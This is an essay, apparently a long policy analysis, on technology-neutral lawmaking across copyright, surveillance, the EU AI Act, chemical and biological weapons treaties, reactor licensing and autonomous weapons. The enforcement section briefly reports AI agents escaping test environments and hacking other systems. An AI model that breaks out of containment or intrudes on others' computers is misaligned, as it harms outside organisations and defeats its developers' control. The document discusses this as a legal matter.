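Since 2002, national regulators have been expected under EU telecommunications law to aim for regulation that "neither imposes nor discriminates in favour of" a particular type of technology. *On technology neutral policies for e-identity* quotes this wording as typical of EU policy. The approach suited an industry in which rival networks provided similar services and officials wanted customers to choose between them.

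Legislators then used the term in other fields without settling what it meant. Reed asked whether neutrality was as desirable as "motherhood and apple pie". Koops grouped its meanings, and Craig's *Technological Neutrality* describes the groups in detail. Neutrality can mean equal treatment, so that the law neither favours any technology nor holds back new ones. It can mean regulating effects instead of means, so that an act that is illegal offline is also illegal online. It can also mean drafting laws in words that will still make sense after the technology changes.

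The aims of technology neutrality can conflict. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) suggests that the law should arguably restrict junk faxes more than junk emails, because faxes cost their recipients more. A legislator concerned with effects would therefore write a separate rule for each, but strictly equal treatment would require a single rule, and a law meant to last would avoid the word "fax".

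Judges who accept neutrality can still disagree about what it requires. In 2006 the Supreme Court of Canada heard a case about a newspaper that had put its articles into an electronic database. The publisher owned the copyright in each issue as a whole, but freelance writers owned the copyright in some of the articles. All nine judges accepted neutrality as a principle, but five decided that the database had broken the newspaper up into separate articles, so the writers had a claim. The other four thought that putting the articles in the database was like stacking old issues on a shelf.

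In *Technological Neutrality*, Craig (2016) distinguishes three readings of the principle. On the narrowest, judges apply the words of the statute to every technology. The Supreme Court of Canada did this in 2015, when it held that the digital copies broadcasters make while preparing a programme count as copies. On a wider reading, judges seek similar results across technologies. The court did this in 2012, when it refused to add up all the song previews that online stores had streamed, because relying on the total would have put digital services at a disadvantage.

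Craig prefers a third reading, in which judges ask what copyright is for and adjust people's rights as technology changes. This would probably give the fairest results if judges agreed on the answer. But in the newspaper case, the majority was mainly concerned with authors' rights and the minority with public access to archives.

### Neutral drafting in copyright law

Supporters of neutral drafting argue that it makes laws last longer, treats people more fairly and leaves less room for evasion. For example, the US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", so authors had rights over works on the internet without a new law.

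Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* argues that neutral drafting has often failed to achieve these aims. Congress has still revised copyright law many times, and courts have applied it inconsistently to similar technologies. Greenberg identifies four problems, which Linford's *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (2016) labels prediction, penumbra, perspective and pretense.

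The first two weaken the claim that neutral laws last. Prediction is a problem because Congress extends old rights to new technologies without knowing what the drawbacks will be. Film studios, for example, opposed Sony's Betamax video recorder but later earned a significant share of their income from pre-recorded cassettes. Linford replies that a law listing the technologies it covers would be even more closely tied to the present. Copyright owners might also have to wait for an agency to tell them whether they had any rights.

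A word's penumbra is the set of cases where people can reasonably disagree about whether the word applies. The classic example, from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, is a rule against vehicles in a park, which might cover a pushchair. Greenberg thinks the penumbra grows as a neutral law ages, partly because legislators assume that the law needs no updating. He expects a ban on skateboards to be clearer than a ban on vehicles. But Linford points out that someone would still have to decide whether a Segway is a skateboard, and that a law listing several technologies has a penumbra around each of them.

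Greenberg's objection about pretense concerns fairness. He doubts that extending old rights to every new technology deserves to be called neutral, because it tends to protect established businesses from newcomers. Linford answers that Congress chose this deliberately and that the law applies equally to every technology. The opposite default would favour newcomers over copyright owners. This is a reasonable defence of the choice, but it implies that neutral wording can still favour one side.

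The argument about evasion depends on perspective, Greenberg's remaining problem. Aereo sent broadcast television to its customers over the internet. Copyright owners control public performances of their work, so Aereo gave each subscriber a separate tiny antenna and argued that each transmission was private. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled against the company because its service had the same commercial purpose as cable television and looked the same to customers. Justice Scalia, dissenting, looked at how the equipment worked and concluded that the subscribers, not Aereo, were transmitting the programmes.

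The neutral wording closed the loophole only because most of the judges looked at the output instead of the machinery. Greenberg found considerable evidence that Congress had wanted courts to do this, but the statute contains no such instruction. Linford thinks a technology-specific law would leave judges with the same choice, because they would have to decide whether a new device was equivalent to a listed one.

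Greenberg proposes mixing the two approaches. Authors would control commercial use of their work in known categories of technology, and an agency would decide whether a new device belonged in one of them. If it did not, its maker could usually still use the work for a fixed fee. Linford thinks courts could achieve some of this under the present law by ordering companies to pay a continuing royalty instead of shutting them down. If so, part of the problem could be fixed by changing the penalties rather than redrafting the law.

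Copyright's many revisions don't show that neutral drafting failed, because nobody knows how many a technology-specific act would have needed over the same period. Statutes and judgments show which technologies a law covers and where lawyers found gaps, but not how many inventors gave up or how many songs went unwritten because of the law.

### One surveillance law in two versions

Congress made the US Pen Register Act more technology-neutral in 2001 by rewriting its main definition. A pen register records whom someone contacts without recording what they say. The original 1986 definition covered a device that identifies "the numbers dialed or otherwise transmitted" on the telephone line to which it is attached. The new definition covered "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information" and excluded the contents of communications.

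| Information collected | 1986 wording | 2001 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Number dialled on a telephone | Covered | Covered |
| Address on an email | Doubtful, because it isn't a number | Covered |
| Web address containing a search term | Doubtful | Unclear, because it is both an address and something the person wrote |
| Words spoken on a call | Not covered | Not covered |

The new wording covers more technologies but makes the boundary between addresses and contents harder to draw. The Act prohibits using pen registers without a court order, but police can get an order simply by certifying that the information is relevant to an investigation. The wider definition therefore extends both the prohibition and this easily met exception to more technologies. To learn which affects privacy more, researchers would need to know how many orders police obtained and what they did with them.

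In 1994, after hearings that were almost entirely about digital telephone switches, Congress required telecommunications companies to make their systems easy to wiretap. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, applied that law to broadband internet and internet telephony, over objections from universities and libraries. The legal scholar Paul Ohm used the law to argue against technology-neutral surveillance laws in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). He argued that neutral wording covers more as technology changes, so the government gains new powers without asking Congress.

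Ohm calls the way technology-specific laws lapse a "technology sunset". He prefers it to a fixed expiry date because it makes officials return to Congress when circumstances have changed.

He also denies that fairness requires neutrality. He thinks legislators should treat similar technologies alike and different ones differently, and that a general principle of neutrality adds nothing when they compare technologies. For example, a border search of a laptop may reveal far more about its owner than a search of a paper notebook.

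Ohm suspects that technology neutrality can even discourage legislators from checking facts. A 1978 law on foreign intelligence had stricter rules for intercepting cables than for intercepting satellite signals. In 2007 officials asked Congress to remove the difference, saying that almost all transoceanic communications had gone by satellite when the law passed. David Kris, a national security lawyer, thought this was exaggerated because satellites and cables had both carried large volumes of communications. If he was right, Congress may have had good reasons for treating them differently. Ohm does not establish which account is correct, but he thinks Congress might have examined both more carefully if it had been less attached to neutrality.

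Ohm's argument is strongest for laws that give power to the government. When such a law lapses, officials lose a power, and the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches still protects people. Ohm acknowledges that this constitutional ban is itself technology-neutral, so the technology-specific laws he favors depend on a technology-neutral rule.

The argument for technology sunsets is weaker for laws that impose duties on companies, because the duty ends when the law lapses. In 1992 Congress passed a law to compensate copyright owners for digital home recording, which was then done on tape. According to Bennett Moses, copyright owners received nothing under that law for the vast amount of copying that was later done over the internet. A technology sunset can force legislators to reconsider a law only if someone with influence needs a replacement.

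### Hidden assumptions and specific remedies

The rest rules for truck drivers assume a human at the wheel. In *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, Birnhack argues that new technologies keep revealing such assumptions in laws that name no technology. He examined the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which drew on laws from the early 1970s. It was more neutral than he expected, but he found hidden technological assumptions in it and concluded that pure neutrality is largely a myth.

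Bennett Moses describes a rule of evidence that didn't mention paper but worked badly for computer records. American courts accepted a business record without testimony from the person who made it only if, among other conditions, it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly update their records and discard the originals, so printouts of sound accounts failed the test. Many courts changed the rule to admit them.

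Even a law with a technology-neutral goal may need a specific rule when a particular design threatens that goal. Hildebrandt and Tielemans (2013), in *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law*, call this the compensation objective. They distinguish it from two other objectives, not stifling innovation and writing laws that don't quickly go out of date.

One example is the EU's 2009 cookie directive. It generally requires websites to ask for consent before storing cookies, which are small files on a visitor's device that let websites recognise people when they return. The right to privacy that the directive protects isn't specific to cookies. But if people can't exercise a general right against a particular technology, the right isn't neutral in practice, because it protects them from some technologies and not others. Websites can also track visitors without cookies, so a specific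 remedy still needs a general rule to cover other methods.

### Keeping laws up to date

Better drafting can solve only some of these problems. Bennett Moses lists four that new technology can cause: the technology may need a special law, or existing law may become uncertain, cover too much or too little, or lose its purpose.

She illustrates the limits of drafting with a rule that all vehicles must have anti-lock brakes (ABS). A more neutral rule would set a maximum stopping distance and let manufacturers choose the brakes. But that rule would still ban a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off anything it hit. A rule against harmful collisions would allow that car, but might not cover a machine that transported people without driving. The only fully neutral version would tell everyone to preserve human life, which is too vague to influence how anyone designs a car.

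Bennett Moses recommends drafting laws at the highest level of generality that still works in practice and relying on institutions to keep them up to date. A legislature can tell an agency to make vehicles safe and leave the stopping distances to its engineers, who can change them faster than politicians can. Judges can interpret old words according to their purpose. Whenever a new technology arrives, law reform bodies can check whether each existing rule still applies and makes sense. Koops makes a similar proposal, combining lasting general laws with more concrete rules that legislators review periodically.

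Institutions have limits too, since an agency with authority over vehicles has no power over a form of travel that doesn't use them. Bennett Moses also relied on a doctrine that required American courts to accept agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. Agencies can still write detailed rules when Congress clearly gives them that power, but they have less freedom to decide what an old law means for a new technology.

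### Rules about uses in the AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it promised a definition of AI that would be as technology-neutral and future-proof as possible. The final definition covers machine-based systems that infer how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It includes systems that follow logical rules as well as those that learn from data.

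A law about AI can't be fully neutral, because its subject is a technology. The Commission meant that the Act would not favour one kind of AI over another. The duties in its original design depend on what people use a system for:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans certain uses, such as social scoring.
- High risk: systems used in areas such as education, policing or migration must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security.
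- Limited risk: users of a chatbot, for example, must know that they are dealing with one.
- Minimal risk: most other systems have no significant new duties.

The high-risk requirements are neutral in that they regulate results. The Act requires accuracy without specifying how to achieve it, and leaves the details to technical standards written by private European standards organisations. Companies can often assess their own compliance. Engineers can update the standards faster than politicians could amend the Act, which is the flexibility Bennett Moses wanted. But deciding how much error or bias is acceptable in a school admissions system is a political question, and industry representatives have a lot of influence in the standards organisations.

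A 2025 study of nine policy documents, including the final EU AI Act, examined how companies, civil society groups and EU institutions used the term "technology neutrality" in debating the law. They often treated "neutral" and "future-proof" as the same thing, but companies stressed freedom to innovate, while civil society groups wanted a law that would keep protecting people as technology changed.

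The term "technology neutrality" could support almost any position. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the AI Act violated neutrality by covering simple systems as well as machine learning. The study responds that exempting simple systems would itself be technology-specific. The nine documents were selected because they mention neutrality or future-proofing, so they are good evidence of how people used those terms but not of how much the terms affected the final vote.

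One study judged the durability of the EU AI Act by its scope, its ability to anticipate risks and its arrangements for enforcement. Technology neutrality helped with scope but had mixed effects on anticipating risks. Developers of high-risk systems must deal with "reasonably foreseeable" risks, which does little about the unforeseeable ones that a future-proof law should also cover. The Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses, but only within the areas already listed. A technology-neutral law can therefore become outdated when people find a new use for AI, even if the technology stays the same.

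### General-purpose models in the AI Act

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The Commission's proposal did not address general-purpose models. It based a system's level of risk on its intended purpose, but the developer of a large language model doesn't choose a purpose for it.

The negotiators added separate duties covering general-purpose models themselves. Every developer of such a model must provide technical documentation and a summary of the training data, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their developers must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

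France, Germany and Italy initially opposed two tiers of duties, arguing that the Act was supposed to regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, and other industry groups raised much the same objection. The model duties did depart from the original design, but that doesn't show they were a mistake, because the original design had left out the most widely useful kind of AI.

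The study concludes that the technology-specific provisions made the Act more durable. Without them it would already have been badly out of date, because a rule for each use can't cover a model whose uses nobody can list. Such models may also create risks during development, before anyone applies them to a particular task. The study therefore argues that lawmakers should judge a provision by whether it widens or narrows the law's reach as technology changes, not by whether it is technology-neutral.

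This argument is convincing about the gap but less convincing about specificity. The Act defines a general-purpose model mainly by its ability to perform many different tasks. That is an attribute of the technology, but a system built quite differently from today's models could also have it. Only the 10^25 threshold specifies a technical quantity. The Act probably became more durable because negotiators added something new to regulate. They worded part of that addition in general terms.

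The threshold also lacks the advantage Ohm claims for specific laws, because the Commission can change it without new legislation. This makes the rule easier to maintain, as Bennett Moses would want, but gives elected politicians less opportunity to reconsider it. The Commission must also review the lists of high-risk uses and bans every year. Civil society groups had complained that the bans could not be updated quickly, and the annual review only partly meets that concern.

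The specific duties also took effect sooner, with those for general-purpose models applying from August 2025. The main high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Legislators had written neutral requirements and left the details to those standards, so companies couldn't easily comply until the standards were finished.

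### Systems with one task and systems with many

Wang and colleagues start from the same facts about general-purpose models but are much more doubtful about regulating them directly. They compare these models with task-specific AI, which developers train to do one job, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan.

Systems that screen job applicants, borrowers and tenants all inform decisions about people and raise similar concerns about discrimination, transparency and accountability. The same duties therefore make sense for all of them, even if they work differently. Colorado passed a law of this kind in 2024, with requirements for high-risk systems across many fields.

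Regulators can also test a task-specific system fairly directly. The developer sets aside some cases with known outcomes, such as old loans, and checks how often the system predicts them correctly. Another evaluator with the same data can repeat the test. A language model has no single task to test, and its score on a set of general questions may be weak evidence of how well it drafts a contract.

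Some American bills fail to make this distinction. One in New Mexico defines AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, but requires developers to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output. A bank could list the factors in a loan model, such as income and past debts, but the developer of a language model couldn't produce a comparable list for a paragraph of text. Although the bill doesn't name a technology, its disclosure requirement is based on a particular kind, as Birnhack would expect.

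One set of neutral duties therefore seems to work better for systems that share a purpose than for models that can do almost anything. Still, Wang and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate uses and effects, and all the steps by which a use leads to harm, rather than write model-specific rules, because they think rules for models tend to be broad but shallow. A duty to publish technical documentation, for example, covers every large model but does little to prevent bad legal advice.

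The AI Act study mostly examines which systems the law can cover, whereas Wang and colleagues ask whether it addresses the causes of harm. They could both be right. A rule about hiring is better than a rule about model size at preventing discrimination against job applicants. But a rule about uses offers little protection if a model is stolen or causes damage during testing, because nobody has yet put it to a regulated use.

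### Enforcement and the research exemption

The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

An early dispute concerns testing. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In October 2026, The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

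According to The Next Web's October report, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such tests beyond its reach. The exemption covers research, testing or development on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but not "testing in real world conditions". This wording is technology-neutral, but it seems to be written for products that can't hurt outsiders until somebody sells them or takes them out of the laboratory. An AI agent with network access can get out without anyone's permission.

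The lawyers' argument is plausible if the model was not yet on the market. The Act describes real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A company that meant to keep its agent inside a simulation wasn't running such a trial. But laboratory work is presumably exempt because it stays in the laboratory, and an agent that hacks another organisation's computers is no longer confined there. The company would also find it much harder to rely on the exemption if it was already selling the same model.

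Even research exempt from the EU AI Act must comply with other EU law, and hacking laws apply whatever tool the intruder uses. But hacking laws generally punish intentional access, and a company whose AI agent escaped against its wishes may not have intended any.

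## Treaties and safety rules that combine general aims with specific lists

The AI Act bases some duties on how people use a system and also sets a specific threshold of training compute. Arms control treaties have used a similar combination for decades. The biological and chemical weapons treaties define what they ban by its purpose, and the chemical treaty also lists named substances so that inspectors know what to look for.

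### The general purpose criterion

Governments can't simply ban all dangerous chemicals and germs, because many have peaceful uses. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, but water companies use it to disinfect drinking water, and vaccine makers grow microbes that cause disease. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore each contain a general purpose criterion, a clause that bans agents based on the purpose for which they are held.

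Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article names no disease. A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, but not tonnes of it. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that the ban covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies whether an organism or a chemist produced them.

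The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, works in much the same way. Article II counts every toxic chemical and the ingredients for making it as chemical weapons, unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

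The treaty bans every poison unless its holder has a permitted purpose, so it covers a new poison from the day someone makes it. Intentions are hard to see, but the amount held is useful evidence of them. A state that says it needs a nerve agent to test gas masks can justify a small stock, but not hundreds of tonnes.

In 1948, a UN commission tried another way of covering future weapons. Its definition of weapons of mass destruction, quoted in a United Nations legal history, includes "any weapons developed in the future" with destructive effects comparable to those of the atomic bomb or the other weapons it names. This definition requires someone to judge whether a new weapon is destructive enough. The purpose criterion doesn't require that judgement, so even a single dose of a new poison is a chemical weapon if its owner intends to murder someone with it.

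The criterion has some unclear cases, mostly about which purposes count. One controversy was over whether the chemical treaty's general ban applied to tear gas and similar agents. *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, by Chayes, Meselson and Smith, responded that every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical, so the criterion applies to it. Police may hold tear gas to control riots at home, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

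The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement but does not define law enforcement. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an incapacitating chemical into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died. The treaty's members argued for years about whether law enforcement could include the use of such chemicals. In 2021, a majority decided that it does not include spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system. A specific list would have settled the question faster, but only for the chemicals it named.

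### What the schedules are for

A state can't declare every toxic chemical on its territory, since that would include household bleach. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore has an annex with three lists, called schedules. Under Article II, these identify chemicals for verification. They determine what states must report and which sites inspectors routinely visit, but the ban on chemical weapons isn't limited to the listed chemicals.

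| Chemical | Routine checks | Banned as a weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no use except as a weapon | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, and inspectors visit the facilities it declares | Yes |
| Schedule 2: some commercial uses, mostly in small amounts | Plants report activity above thresholds that run from 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year | Yes |
| Schedule 3: large commercial uses | Plants report production above 30 tonnes a year | Yes |
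| In no schedule | Usually none, though large organic chemical plants must report | Yes |

Routine verification depends on the treaty's schedules of chemicals, but the treaty also allows challenge inspections, which do not. In a challenge inspection, one member asks the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect any site in another member's territory. No state has ever requested one, probably because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing and a correct one might still be impossible to prove in time.

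### Novichok agents

Novichok agents are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed late in the Cold War. The Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov disclosed the programme in 1992, shortly before governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its schedules didn't include these agents.

On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess died that July after her partner gave her a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

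The treaty banned the agent even though the schedules didn't list it. Murder isn't a permitted purpose, so the agent was a chemical weapon under Article II. A state that held it as a weapon also had to declare it, though a state willing to break the ban was unlikely to do so. The omission did leave a gap in routine verification, because a laboratory could hold the agent for supposedly defensive research without the limits and inspections that apply to Schedule 1 chemicals.

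In November 2019 the treaty's members adopted two proposals to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. The additions took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. They were the first changes to the schedules since the treaty came into force.

The new list proved incomplete within eleven weeks. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the OPCW found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones. It wasn't on the list, but the general ban covered it.

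Earlier listing seems unlikely to have prevented the Salisbury attack. The attackers needed very little of the agent, and inspectors who check factories and declared laboratories would probably never have found it. The schedules are much better suited to detecting production in the quantities an army would need. Listing an agent also draws attention to it, which may be one reason governments were slow to do so.

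### The biological treaty and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has a general ban but no lists of specific agents and no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there as a permanent member.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place at Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't send anyone to check. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin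 admitted the programme in 1992. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson later showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

The Soviet stocks clearly fell under the definition in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, because nobody could have justified them as peaceful. According to the ICRC, the treaty's members have had no disputes about the definition since they signed the treaty. A more precise definition would not have made the Soviet violation easier to detect.

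Adding a list might not have been enough either. Vaynman and Volpe graded chemical and biological technology alike, but biological stocks are harder to inspect. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, so an inspector can compare a factory's stocks with what its customers buy. Microbes multiply, so a plant can destroy its stock before a visit and grow it again from one vial. Inspectors could use a list of diseases to decide which laboratories to visit, but the quantities they found there would be much less informative than those at a chemical factory.

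*Strengthening the BWC and Criminalizing Biological Weapons Under International Law* (Meselson, 1997) described negotiations to add legally binding verification measures to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that the inspections would miss cheating and could expose secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

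Meselson's paper also covered efforts to make biological weapons a crime for which courts could try individuals. A purpose-based definition suits a court, which looks at one case after the event and can hear witnesses about the defendant's intent. An inspector arrives before anyone has proved anything and needs to know in advance what to count. This is probably the main reason a prohibition can be general while verification has to be specific.

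Timing may also explain some of the difference between the two treaties, though. Governments finished the chemical treaty after the Cold War, when Moscow was much more willing to accept inspectors. In 1972, the Soviet Union might have refused any verification. The chemical treaty's inspections also haven't stopped all cheating. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators concluded that in 2017 its air force dropped sarin, which is in Schedule 1, and chlorine, which isn't in any schedule.

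### A reactor rule for every design

Reactor regulators have less trouble finding what they regulate, but a rule written for one design may not make sense for another. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has mostly licensed light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries heat away from the fuel. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the agency's older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, are largely tailored to large plants of this type. For example, Part 50 sets a limit of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit on how hot the metal tubes around the fuel may get in an accident, if the tubes are made of particular alloys. Some newer designs dissolve the fuel in molten salt and have no such tubes.

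In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write "technology-inclusive" rules that would work for any commercial reactor. The agency published the resulting rules, Part 53, on 30 March 2026. They took effect on 29 April, according to NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Two weeks after publication, the NRC corrected errors in the text. Part 53 is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that companies can still apply under the older rules.

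The nuclear industry's lawyers and trade press have mostly welcomed Part 53. Morgan Lewis calls it far more flexible than the older rules, and Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) says the rule arrived more than a year before Congress's deadline. According to Nuclear Engineering International, NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and think application costs could fall by half. These forecasts concern speed and cost rather than safety. If a review took 18 months, a company that applied on the day the rule took effect would get its answer in late October 2027.

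### From a risk target to evidence about one design

Part 53 lets designers use risk analysis to work out many of the safety measures a plant needs. The NRC's safety goals, a policy statement from 1986, are an example of a general target. One goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' risk of dying promptly in an accident of any kind. When the NRC set this goal, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit is about 5 in 10 million a year, whatever the reactor's design.

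To show that a design meets such a goal, engineers list the events that could start an accident and follow each one through the plant's safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooling fails badly enough to damage the fuel once in 10,000 years, that the containment building then leaks one time in 20, and that such a leak would kill one in 50 of the people nearby. The annual risk to a neighbour is:

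1/10,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1 in 10 million

This sequence uses up a fifth of the limit. The engineers repeat the calculation for every other sequence they can think of and add up the results.

Almost every number in the calculation depends on the reactor's design. A light-water reactor can lose its water, while a molten-salt reactor can leak the fuel itself. The NRC has long used the frequency of core damage, meaning severe damage to the fuel, as a proxy for public risk from light-water plants. That proxy has no obvious meaning when the fuel is supposed to be liquid, so the applicant and the regulator have to find another.

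New designs also lack a track record. A company would need about 30,000 years of reactor operation without core damage to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of core damage is below one in 10,000 a year. All the world's power reactors together have run for roughly 20,000 years. The evidence therefore has to come from computer models and tests of individual parts, and reviewers of an unfamiliar design have fewer past failures to compare these results with. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* advises applicants to start their risk assessments early because delays could cancel out the time the new rule is supposed to save.

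Part 53 therefore moves much of the technical detail from the regulations into each company's application, where the NRC's reviewers have to judge it. Crootof and Ard's point that neutral rules give more power to whoever interprets them applies here. The quality of a licence will depend a good deal on whether the agency has enough people who understand reactors cooled by salt or gas as well as those cooled by water.

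### The case for specific reactor rules

In *Foreword*, Clarke (2017), a consultant on information technology, argued that safety at Windscale, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima required technology-specific rules. He thought a general rule covering every dangerous industry would either be too vague to deal with nuclear risks or impose unaffordable demands on everyone else. He suggested that lawmakers choose and declare the scope of each neutral rule.

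Part 53 fits this advice fairly well, because it is neutral between reactor designs but doesn't apply to coal plants or chemical factories. Clarke's examples also show why it is hard to write one detailed rule for all reactors. Three Mile Island and Fukushima were light-water plants, but the Windscale reactor, which caught fire, was cooled by air, so a rule about emergency water supplies would have made little sense there.

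A better argument for specific rules is that risk analysis covers only the accidents somebody has thought of. A specific rule can preserve what people learned from an unexpected accident. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, for example, the NRC ordered American plants with similar containment buildings to install reliable vents. An engineer who underestimates the chance of a large flood can still meet a general risk target on paper, but must install the required vent anyway. But such a rule may not apply to the next design, so it seems sensible to keep specific requirements for familiar reactors and ask for extra safety margins in unfamiliar ones.

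### Defining an autonomous weapon

Governments are now deciding in Geneva what a rule on autonomous weapons should depend on. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of experts from the treaty's 128 member states agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. The text, quoted in legal scholar Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, without intervention by a human operator.

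The description doesn't mention AI and depends on what a machine can do without a person. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, gives an example of an autonomous weapon older than modern AI: Phalanx, a gun system that has defended ships since 1980 and can find, track and fire at a target without operator input. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats the ability to select a target as the core of the definition, because this ability separates autonomous weapons from software that only informs a human decision. The definition may therefore cover Phalanx, but it excludes even the most advanced AI model if an officer approves each target the model recommends, however brief the officer's review.

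The experts considered defining these weapons by their purpose or primary function, as the chemical treaty does, but didn't adopt those proposals. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing". Capability is probably the better test here. Purpose helps separate a poison from a medicine, but every system under discussion in these talks is already part of a weapon. A purpose test would also let a state exempt a fully autonomous drone by saying it intends to keep a human in charge.

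The definition is very broad because it is based on capability. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. In Sari's example, a missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so the station wouldn't have counted as part of the weapon. The adopted text covers components "operating together". The chair said this means the same thing, but Sari doubts it, because in a network of sensors and weapons almost any sensor might contribute to an attack. States might then have to legally review equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

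In December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), stated that the laws of war apply to every weapon "regardless of the technology used". The chair later removed this technology-neutral phrase, explaining that some rules concern specific weapons and don't apply to others (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

### The November 2026 decision and the missing inspectors

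On 21 November 2026 the convention's members agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules and that the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

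The December draft contained fairly specific measures for keeping weapons under human control. It said states should limit the types of target, the length and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make by itself, and should be able to switch the system off in time. Rival governments mostly can't check these things, though a commander can. The draft left legal reviews and investigations to each state and did not provide for international inspections. Turkey stated in September that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data.

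Without inspections, the proposed rules would resemble the biological treaty more than the chemical one. They might also be harder to verify than either, because the same drone could attack with or without a human decision depending on its software. An inspector who tested the drone could learn what it can do, but not whether a person chose the target in a particular attack.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions that outsiders could check more easily: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The rule would prohibit attacking a bus that had carried soldiers in the morning, because it might be carrying civilians by the time the weapon struck. Investigators can often tell from the wreckage whether a weapon hit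 a tank or a bus, though they would still have to prove that no human had picked the target.

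## AI chips compared with nuclear material

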